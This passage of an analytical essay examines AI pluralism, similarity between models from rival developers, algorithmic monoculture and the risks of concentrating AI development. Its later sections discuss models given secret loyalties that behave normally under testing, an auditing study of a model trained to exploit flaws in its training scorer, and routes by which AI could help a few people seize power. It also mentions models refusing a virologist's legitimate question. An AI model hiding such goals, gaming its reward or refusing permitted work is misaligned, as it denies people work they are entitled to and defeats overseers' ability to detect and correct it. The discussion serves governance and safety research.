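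Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They warn that a badly chosen window could present weak views as equal to well-supported ones, and that steering a model towards the views of a broad group could produce stereotypes.

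Overton pluralism partly answers Berlin, because it can show what people would give up with each choice. Steering fits Rawls's view, since it leaves the choice with the user. Distributional pluralism would help Mill least, though it may sound like his idea. He wanted new ideas to get more of a hearing than their present support would give them. A model matched to British opinion in 1800 would hardly ever have argued for votes for women, a cause Mill later took to Parliament.

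Testing for Overton pluralism requires two measures. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of people's views that a model includes, and validity as the share of the model's views that people support. If people hold five views and a model lists eight, including four of the five, its coverage is 80% (4/5) and its validity is 50% (4/8). A model could raise its coverage by listing every view imaginable, but its validity would fall.

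The results vary greatly with the task. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. When researchers told Gemini 2.5 to write reviews as a range of different characters, its reviews covered 98% of the topics human reviewers raised. This standard is easy to meet, because a topic counted as covered if it appeared even once.

In a harder test, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and asked models how proposed rules should change. Only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback matched comments from real people. Some of the rest may have been sensible, but it was usually more general and lacked the evidence and personal experience that people offered. Most of the models agreed most with government commenters, matching up to 68% of their claims, and least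 with labour unions, matching as few as 26%. Telling the models to answer as particular kinds of people didn't remove this skew.

A model can also describe several values and still act on only one of them. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), frontier models often acknowledged values on both sides of a medical decision, but each model made much the same recommendation every time, and different models had different priorities. A patient who uses one model may therefore read a balanced discussion without learning that another model would recommend something else. This is some of the clearest evidence that having a choice of models can give people access to different values.

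A neutral tone doesn't guarantee a wide range of views either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that models which covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer that trains its model to sound centrist may leave out views that many people hold.

Better methods are available. *VISPA* (2026) steers a model towards several values by changing its internal activity while it writes, without retraining it, and performed well on all three forms of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to present several views by itself. However, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models with similarly accurate answers can differ greatly in how closely they follow an organisation's way of deciding. Checking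 only final answers could therefore miss that a model has copied a viewpoint's conclusions but not its priorities.

Even if these methods worked perfectly, the developer would still make all the decisions in the table's last column. It could also withdraw the options later, which would be especially serious if its values had become hard to replace.

### Whether more developers bring more variety

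Critics of concentration often assume that more developers would offer more variety. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot. They had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times, using settings that encourage variety. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, up to a maximum of 1.

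When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Two other models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but this is weaker evidence because Alibaba made both.

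Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike on this scale. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answer pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study, and 20 to 32% of the answer pairs scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models seem to converge, but less than the raw scores suggest.

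In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 80.5% of the metaphors for time included a river. It's unclear how much this shows about sameness among models, because people have linked time with rivers since antiquity and neither team measured how often people do so now. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that their strongest prompts for variety cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers the team could classify, although the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Jiang and colleagues would rather build variety into training so that users don't have to ask for it. A company could also add such prompts behind the scenes.

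In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) made the missing comparison with humans, using three tasks: finding unusual uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, they measured what share of the answers from one group of people closely matched an answer from a model. They then measured what share closely matched an answer from a second group of people of equal size.

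| Share of people's answers with a close match | Unusual uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, low randomness | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Models, higher randomness | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Second group of people | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Changing one setting more than doubled the models' coverage on two of the tasks. By contrast, each model that Yang and colleagues added to a pool contributed less than the one before, and the whole pool still covered less than a single group of people. The five models came from companies on three continents (Alibaba, Meta and Mistral) but gave much the same range of answers. They were small, and the best models of late 2026 might do better. The tested models were weakest on the unusual answers that Mill, who praised eccentricity, would probably have valued most, such as stories that brought in characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

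Nobody has established why models from different companies resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources, or that text written by one company's model may end up in another's training data. Deliberately distilling a rival's model would have the same effect. If most developers imitate the same few leaders, another developer may add very little variety.

### When many firms rely on the same judgement

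Similar models matter more when firms use them to make decisions about people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies firms that can judge job applicants independently or all use the same algorithm. It proves that the firms can make worse hires when they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any of their own managers.

The following example simplifies their model. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 2, and Cal is worth 0. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's manager ranks the applicants correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The algorithm is right 80% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

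| Who gets the jobs | Total value | Separate managers | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 12 | 49% | 80% |
| Ana and Cal | 10 | 42% | 0% |
| Ben and Cal | 2 | 9% | 20% |
| Average value | | 10.26 | 10 |

With separate managers, the firms overlook Ana only if both managers are wrong, whereas one mistake by the algorithm is enough. But each firm gains by switching to the algorithm. Switching raises the average value of its hire from 5.13 to 5.82 if its rival relies on a manager, and from 4.82 to 5 if its rival already uses the algorithm. So both switch, and each ends up with an average of 5 instead of 5.13.

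The loss from sharing an algorithm is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than about 83% of the time. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4%, and there is none under some assumptions about ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that sharing an algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms respond strategically to the algorithm instead of just following its recommendations.

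A small average loss can still hide serious harm to particular people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies people who get a bad result from every decision-maker. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.2³, or 0.8%, of those applicants. If all three actually reject 4%, that is five times the rate expected from independent mistakes. The paper uses this ratio to measure the problem.

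"Picking on the Same Person" tested whether models that share training data are more likely to fail the same people. It trained models for different tasks on either one shared set of people's records or separate samples. Sharing records generally made these overlapping failures more common, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. A firm that checked only its own model's accuracy would therefore miss the problem. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for racial bias might miss it too.

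Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. On photographs, models trained from scratch failed on the same images more often than models adapted from a common base, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On text, the result depended on how they adapted the base model. So companies that use the same data could repeat each other's mistakes, but sharing a base model might not have that effect if they adapt it differently.

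Raghavan, who also worked on the original hiring model, replied with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that if 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job regardless of how many algorithms the firms use. Sharing an algorithm may change which ten people those are.

This is a good reply for jobs, but not for access to AI. If every developer's model refuses a virologist's legitimate question, nobody else gets an answer in her place. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about film awards, since nothing stops every jury from honouring the same actor.

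Hedden and Raghavan also show that one algorithm can perform as well as many, or better, if it combines many independent judgements. This supports the idea that a single developer could serve everyone. But someone would first have to produce those judgements, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling resembles Mill's. A new treatment may do badly in its first few cases through bad luck. If every doctor follows advice based on the same record, they may all stop using the treatment, and nobody will learn that it was better. Suppose the chance of this is 20%. If five groups of doctors kept separate records and each had the same 20% chance of giving up on the treatment, the chance that all five did so would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Hedden and Raghavan proved that separate groups are more likely to identify the better option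 over a long enough period.

A shared system can reduce this risk by trying uncertain options, as many online platforms do, and some people will ignore its advice anyway. But a developer would have to decide which unpopular options deserved a trial, and Mill didn't trust any single authority with that decision.

### What the number of developers changes

The three objections differ in how much they make pluralism depend on the number of developers. Berlin's objection depends mostly on training. A single developer could present conflicts between values honestly, and the tests suggest that its training methods, instructions and settings would affect the range of answers more than adding another similar company would.

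For Rawls, the number of developers matters more, because steering a model helps only within the limits its developer sets. The medical study suggests that models from different developers weigh values differently, so even a second or third developer can give people a real alternative. That benefit is smaller if they all set the same limits.

To meet Mill's objection, developers must be independent as well as numerous. Three companies with different data, raters and aims would probably provide more useful experiments than thirty that copied the leader. Open weights would help too, because people with unusual aims could retrain a model without paying to build one.

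*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further. "Judge" models would assess thousands of specialised models for accuracy, ethics and other qualities, and software "routers" would then send each question to the most suitable one. Most of the team work at Martian, a company that develops such routers. This system could give small developers an audience, but whoever ran the router and chose the judges would decide which models people used, so users would need to be able to change the router and judges too.

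User control therefore partly substitutes for having more developers, but it is most secure when the developer can't take it away. A labour union that disliked the skew in the *DOCKET* results could retrain an open-weight model on its members' comments. If the only capable model were closed, the union would need the developer's permission to do this.

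## What happens if the few turn out badly

A developer can withdraw any permission it gives, so people who depend on a few developers also depend on how those developers behave for as long as they lead the field. The case for concentration assumes that the few are safe and well run. Someone would have to show that this is true of a particular developer now, and it would have to stay true after that developer beat its rivals, replaced its leaders or came under a different government.

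### How outsiders could tell

A few years without a serious accident are only weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. The careful developer has a 94% chance of getting through three years without one (0.98³), and the careless developer has a 73% chance (0.9³). If you initially think a developer is equally likely to be either kind, three years without an accident should make you only 56% confident that it is careful. Ten years would bring you to 70%.

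Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but he thinks this is partly luck. He also writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

Most outsiders know much less than Benton. When two watchdog groups compiled "The OpenAI Files", a dossier on how OpenAI is run, they had to rely on sources such as legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, according to Fortune (2025). Even METR, which has seen internal documents, doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Employees are therefore the best witnesses, and several quit publicly in the autumn of 2026.

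Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Neither company replied immediately, although Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested. This makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong.

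Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his view that the company was doing what it could but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) interprets the exchange as describing a trap in which no company believes it can stop alone.

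Hubinger's answer casts doubt on the premise. If the person in charge of the problem at a company known for its caution has no plan for solving it, then calling a company "safe" with much more capable AI can only mean that it is safer than the others. A government that gave Anthropic an exclusive licence might be choosing the best available candidate without knowing whether it was good enough.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company in October. He thought its culture was at fault and wanted AI developers to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI uses a method it calls iterative deployment, in which it looks for problems after release and improves its safeguards in response. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns,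 Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson objects that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is probably true, but it doesn't answer Robinson's complaint that OpenAI improves its safeguards only after failures.

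Resignations don't show how common such worries are inside a company, because contented employees rarely announce that they are staying. But they suggest that even insiders disagree about whether the leading developers are well run, so a regulator choosing the safest few would be relying on contested evidence.

### Whether a good developer stays good

OpenAI's history offers the best evidence on what success does to a developer, because it began as a non-profit with unusual safeguards against its own ambitions. In mid-2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment team" meant to prevent AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. The team received about 1 to 2%, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised by Tech Brew, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024. Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had also dissolved a seven-person team responsible for keeping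 its AGI work true to its founding mission.

That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later resigned. Four days later, news broke that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was also leaving. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told *Wired* that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Success at building models can therefore strain a safety team even if nobody decides to neglect it.

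Not every departure concerned accidents. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, quit in March over the company's dealings with the Pentagon, according to *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026). So a developer can be technically careful and still turn out badly, in its own staff's view, because of who it agrees to work for.

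Some evidence points the other way. Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model to strengthen internal security. OpenAI also has a safety panel, led by computer science professor Zico Kolter, that can halt releases. One of the company's sharpest critics told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the panel, particularly if it could hire staff.

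The most important test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He returned within days, and most of the board left. Whether or not Altman deserved to lose his job, a board that can't dismiss a chief executive against the wishes of the staff has much less power than its legal documents suggest. The employees who supported him also had a financial interest in the company's success, and staff have more to lose as a company becomes more valuable.

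A government-controlled project would have a different succession problem. The United States can change presidents every four years, and the new president would inherit the project, including its staff, data centres and models. People who want such a project because they trust the current administration should ask whether they would also trust the candidate they like least to run it.

Safety-minded employees could be a safeguard in either case, if they stayed at the companies. But on 8 October, in a letter titled *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio asked them to leave. Bengio, whose research helped to create deep learning, addressed the letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies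 wasn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also said that each American company claims it must win because only it would use AI morally, and he rejected that claim.

Bengio has an interest in this too, because he asked readers to consider joining LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, or similar groups. If the most worried employees take his advice and leave, the companies lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous launch, and the public loses potential witnesses. If they stay, their presence may reassure outsiders more than it should. Benton's choice avoids part of this dilemma, since an evaluator can still examine the companies from outside, but only as far as the companies allow.

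### Why it matters whether a holder can be replaced

Nobody can guarantee that a company or government will stay good for decades, so much depends on what happens after it goes bad. Suppose one organisation controls the most powerful AI. It starts out good, but each year it has a 2% chance of turning bad, in the sense of using its control against everyone else's interests. If nobody can remove it, the chance that it has gone bad within 30 years is:

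1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

Now suppose that people have a 25% chance each year of replacing a bad holder with a good one. Let b be the long-run share of years in which the holder is bad. Over time, holders must turn bad as often as people replace bad ones, so:

0.02 × (1 − b) = 0.25 × b, and b = 0.02/0.27 = 7.4%

The table gives the chance that the holder is bad in year 30, for different assumptions.

| Yearly chance of going bad | Nobody can remove it | 5% yearly chance of replacement | 25% yearly chance of replacement |
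|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| 2% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| 5% | 79% | 48% | 17% |

A holder that is five times as likely to go bad as another can still be the better choice if people can replace it. In the table, the replaceable holder is bad in year 30 in 17% of cases, compared with 26% for the more reliable holder that nobody can remove. The gap keeps growing, because without removal the chance of a bad holder approaches 100%. Over a long period, whether anyone can remove a developer probably matters more than how careful it is, though much of the debate about concentration is about which developers are the most careful.

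If the few turn out badly, customers, a board, a court or voters could replace them. Most of these checks work better when there are several capable developers, because getting rid of a bad one doesn't mean losing the technology.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect. A bad holder will try to make itself harder to remove, and it may have the best AI to help it. Suppose it has a 25% chance of losing control and a 5% chance of securing its position forever in each bad year. One bad period in six would then end in lock-in, meaning that people could no longer replace their rulers. The chance of lock-in would be about 8% within 30 years and 26% within a century.

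Replacement also does little about sudden disasters. If a careless developer releases a model that starts a pandemic, removing the developer's managers the following year won't undo the deaths. The argument therefore applies mainly to misrule, which takes time, and leaves the earlier case for keeping dangerous biological capabilities in few hands mostly intact.

### How AI could weaken the usual checks

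Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that AI could remove this dependence. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. If AI systems could do this work, a small group could carry out a large project without persuading anyone else that it was acceptable.

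Suppose a plot to seize power needs help from 100 people, and each has a 3% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. If AI does the work of all but five, the chance falls to 14%. If the most principled employees have already left, so that each remaining person has only a 1% chance of exposing the plot, it falls to 5%. Bengio's advice would therefore do the most damage in companies that had already automated most of their work.

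*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law, such as military AI loyal to a head of state. Someone inside an AI developer could give its models secret loyalties. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would let them plan, persuade and hack better than anyone trying to stop them.

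Of the three dangers, exclusive access depends most directly on the number of developers. Competition gives companies a strong reason to sell their best systems before a rival does, but a developer without rivals could keep its best model to itself indefinitely. The courts, journalists and legislators that are supposed to restrain it would then have to work with weaker AI systems.

A model with a secret loyalty would behave normally in tests but favour one person's interests when it mattered. It could also pass the loyalty on if it helped to train its successors. Hadshar worries that other people would struggle to find such a loyalty, especially if one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the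 model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it prompts failed. The model's aim was to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used in training, so the experiment didn't test how well auditors would do against an insider trying to hide a loyalty. But it suggests that outsiders would need much more access than customers have.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States that still holds elections, but in which AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties select candidates. Nobody has a job, and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar's article adds that governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented workers pay more tax. That reason would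 disappear if AI companies supplied nearly all government revenue.

Such a regime might be unusually hard to end. Strikes would give workers no leverage if the economy didn't need them, and a rebellion would face automated forces that never refuse an order. AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler died. If one group ruled the whole world, there would also be no foreign power to defeat it.

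Obedient AI could also strengthen the checks. If developers trained every model to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, a plotter would face the same refusal from millions of copies. That might be more dependable than counting on a KGB unit to disobey orders. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, so it protects the public only if somebody else can verify that it is still there.

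### Reasons to expect something better

Even if power became extremely concentrated, AI might make everyone rich. Suppose the economy grew to 100 times its present size. A ruler could then give everyone twice today's average income with 2% of total income, so even a slightly generous ruler might do it. Hadshar accepts that most people could live better than the richest do now, if the powerful allowed it. But she points out that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them comparatively little. People living on such gifts would also be like the slave with the kind master, because their comfort would last only as long as the ruler was willing to keep giving.

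Rulers who could never lose power would also have less reason to be brutal, since autocrats censor and torture partly because they fear being overthrown. Hadshar replies that spite and fanaticism would remain. The argument also applies only once a ruler feels secure, and the incentive to crush opponents would be strongest before then. And a ruler who no longer feared the public would have less need to keep promises to it.

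A third hope is that decent people will end up in charge. Reaching that position may take unusual competence, or the winners may have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. Decent leaders seem more likely if a government openly picks a developer than if someone seizes control, since people willing to stage a coup probably have other bad traits. Even if the first leader is decent, later ones may not be, just as Julius Caesar's successors included both Augustus and Nero.

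The best reply is that power may stay dispersed by default. AI might not speed up AI research enough for one company to pull far ahead, or competition might keep strong models available to customers. Existing institutions might also adapt, because nearly everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if a small group took over. A would-be dictator might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against him. In late 2026, open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, which gives this view some support.

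However, this reply gives little support to the case for fewer developers. The reply depends on rivalry, wide access and independent institutions to prevent tyranny, but licensing only one or two developers would remove much of the rivalry and possibly some of the access.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

The two dangers can be put into one calculation. Let L be how bad permanent tyranny would be compared with a catastrophe such as human extinction, so that L = 1 means they are equally bad. Judged by these two risks alone, having few developers is better if:

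fall in catastrophe risk > L × rise in tyranny risk

Suppose concentration would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 6% but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 2% to 8%. If L is the value tyranny would destroy as a fraction of the value extinction would destroy, having few developers is exactly as good as having many when 4 = 6L, or L ≈ 0.67. Someone who thinks tyranny would destroy half as much value as extinction (L = 0.5) should therefore prefer few developers, while someone who thinks it would destroy just as much (L = 1) should prefer many.

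| Catastrophe risk | Tyranny risk | Few developers are better if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 6% | Rises from 2% to 8% | 0.67 |
| Falls from 10% to 8% | Rises from 2% to 8% | 0.33 |
| Falls from 10% to 6% | Rises from 2% to 4% | 2 |

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the 4-point fall and the 6-point rise could each be off by 2 points either way, the break-even value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.5, a range that probably includes most people's views of L. In the last row, halving the risk of tyranny under concentration triples the break-even value, which suggests that supporters of concentration would gain a lot from limiting the power of the few.

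The value of L is also open to disagreement. People under a tyranny might still have lives worth living, while extinction would leave no one alive, which suggests a value below 1. But a regime that caused suffering on a vast scale could be worse than extinction, which would put L above 1. L would also be much higher if the catastrophe were one that humanity could recover from, such as a cyberattack that killed a million people, because a permanent tyranny would outlast the recovery.

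The formula leaves out some important connections between the risks. The struggle to become the one developer could make people reckless, as Hadshar warns, so the risk of catastrophe might rise before it fell. Some measures also reduce both dangers. For example, an audit that can find a secret loyalty to a chief executive could also find a goal that the AI acquired by accident. The formula also ignores milder outcomes, such as a few companies having too much influence for 20 years, which seem more likely than either extreme.

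The formula also measures only results, so it leaves out objections like Christiano's and Pettit's, which apply even if the few never become tyrants. One could penalize concentration for denying people an equal say, but that treats a right as something a good enough outcome can outweigh. Someone who rejects that tradeoff will say that we can at most use the formula to choose between arrangements that people had a fair chance to accept.

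In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons (the Delphi method). Power centralisation ranked fourth in severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5, a negligible difference from the top three risks, which all scored 3.49. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, about 24% picked power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 27%.

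| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures can't go straight into the formula. The category covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, all far less severe than permanent tyranny. The experts also had only a brief description of the countermeasures, so they may have imagined different ones.

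The comparison with competitive dynamics is still useful because that category includes racing. The experts thought practical measures could cut the danger from racing by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two fifths. If they are right, accepting more concentration to reduce racing would be unwise, since other measures can reduce the danger from racing more than the danger from concentration.

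### A tentative verdict against one Western project

Hadshar and Davidson analyzed a merger of the West's AGI projects for Forethought. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because of the risk from concentrated power. But they stress that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad", and that nobody should be very confident that it would be good.

They expect a merger to bring small benefits, partly because it would probably intensify the race with China. The dangers seem larger to them. A merger would leave fewer independent experts able to expose wrongdoing, and would tie the project closely to the US government, where only one president would oversee it. They had seen no plan with strong enough checks, and they ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. In terms of the formula, they expect a small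 fall in catastrophe risk and a large rise in tyranny risk, so few developers would be better only if L were low. They would rather improve both kinds of arrangement than push for a merger.

Others have drawn the opposite conclusion. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the US government would and should take charge of building superintelligence. He thought that private companies couldn't protect it from spies and that constitutional checks and a military chain of command were safer than trusting the head of a startup. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* and proposed giving a single international body the exclusive right to develop advanced AI.

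Aschenbrenner's comparison is persuasive up to a point, since American courts and elections have a much longer record of removing people from power than OpenAI's board does. But they built that record when presidents needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. If AI removes that need, courts and elections might not work as well, and a national project would put the AI in the hands of the government they are supposed to restrain. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal would not depend on a single president, but it would leave no foreign rival if the consortium itself went bad.

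## Arrangements that keep few developers but divide their power

A single world body would have no foreign rival to restrain it, so its founders would have to build in any restraints. Several proposals accept having one or a few developers but aim to spread ownership of their AI, decisions about it, or its use.

These proposals look reasonable as long as everyone follows the rules. The harder case is a developer that has gained a decisive lead and whose leaders want to drop the rules. Other people would have to notice, be willing to object, and be able to make the leaders pay for it. Roughly, the rules hold if:

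chance that others notice × chance that they act × cost they can impose > what the leaders gain

Suppose others would notice a violation of the rules 90% of the time, act on it half of those times, and could impose a penalty of 300. The expected penalty is 135, so leaders who would gain 100 by breaking the rules have a reason to obey. If their lead halves the penalty others can impose, the expected penalty falls to 67.5 and the rules no longer deter them, even though others are just as likely to notice. A decisive lead probably also increases the gain from breaking the rules.

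### Worldwide shareholding

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which private companies develop AGI and people and governments everywhere are encouraged to buy their shares. The companies would decide what to build and whom to sell it to. The host government, the United States in the main example, would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and offers it for comparison with other options, without much conviction that it is best.

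The plan works with several companies or with one. To create a single "AGI Corp", the government might restrict rivals' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy those rivals. Having one company keeps the main safety benefit of concentration, because a developer with no close rival can pause. Foreign shareholders would have a little less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Rich and powerful shareholders in every country would have a reason to resist any government that tried to seize it.

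Bostrom also argues that shareholding would be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a lower coefficient, 0.90 to 0.92, for share ownership worldwide. He accepts that most people in poor countries would own almost nothing either way, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf.

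Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that accept common AI rules could buy the others, and founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. If the company issued a billion ordinary shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, the two classes would have a billion votes each, so the owners of 0.1% of the company would control half the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread too, but the share structure alone wouldn't ensure this.

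Much of the plan aims to stop the host government from taking over the company. AGI Corp could put data centres and model weights abroad, and governments could protect investors by treaty. Foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys. If M countries hold keys and the data centres run only while at least N of them keep sending signed messages, M − N + 1 countries must withhold their messages to shut the data centres down. With nine countries and N = 4, that is six countries.

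If the company's leaders wanted to drop the rules, directors and any officials working inside the company might notice. Shareholders could vote the leaders out, unless the leaders held the 1,000-vote shares. The host government could object most forcefully, because it has laws, courts and police. But the measures that protect the company from a greedy president would also make it harder for a responsible president to stop a rogue company. If the government and the company's leaders broke the rules together, other shareholders could sue, but mostly in that government's courts, so the foreign keys would matter more than lawsuits.

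Critics doubted that even the United States could credibly promise not to seize such a valuable company. Bostrom replied that this makes the plan less likely but not less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds suggests investors still trust the country's promises. His first point is weak, because a promise gives China no reason to slow down if China doesn't believe it.

Other critics objected that the plan does little about a company that tries to take over the world. Bostrom answered that either the company or the government could refuse to deploy a dangerous system, whereas a government project has only one such veto. This is an advantage as long as the company and the government are independent. But Bostrom also expects that very fast progress may require an unusually close relationship between them, which might weaken the second veto when it is most needed.

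Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom thinks it might be bad to punish people financially after the fact for following the incentives they had. He would rely on moral criticism instead, and says the plan is compatible with higher taxes as long as they don't approach 100%.

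### An Intelsat for AGI

Another way to share ownership is to give it mainly to governments. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks for lessons in Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members invested money and received satellite service, technical information and a return. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and paid other firms to build it.

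Members' votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts, launches and some technical choices, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

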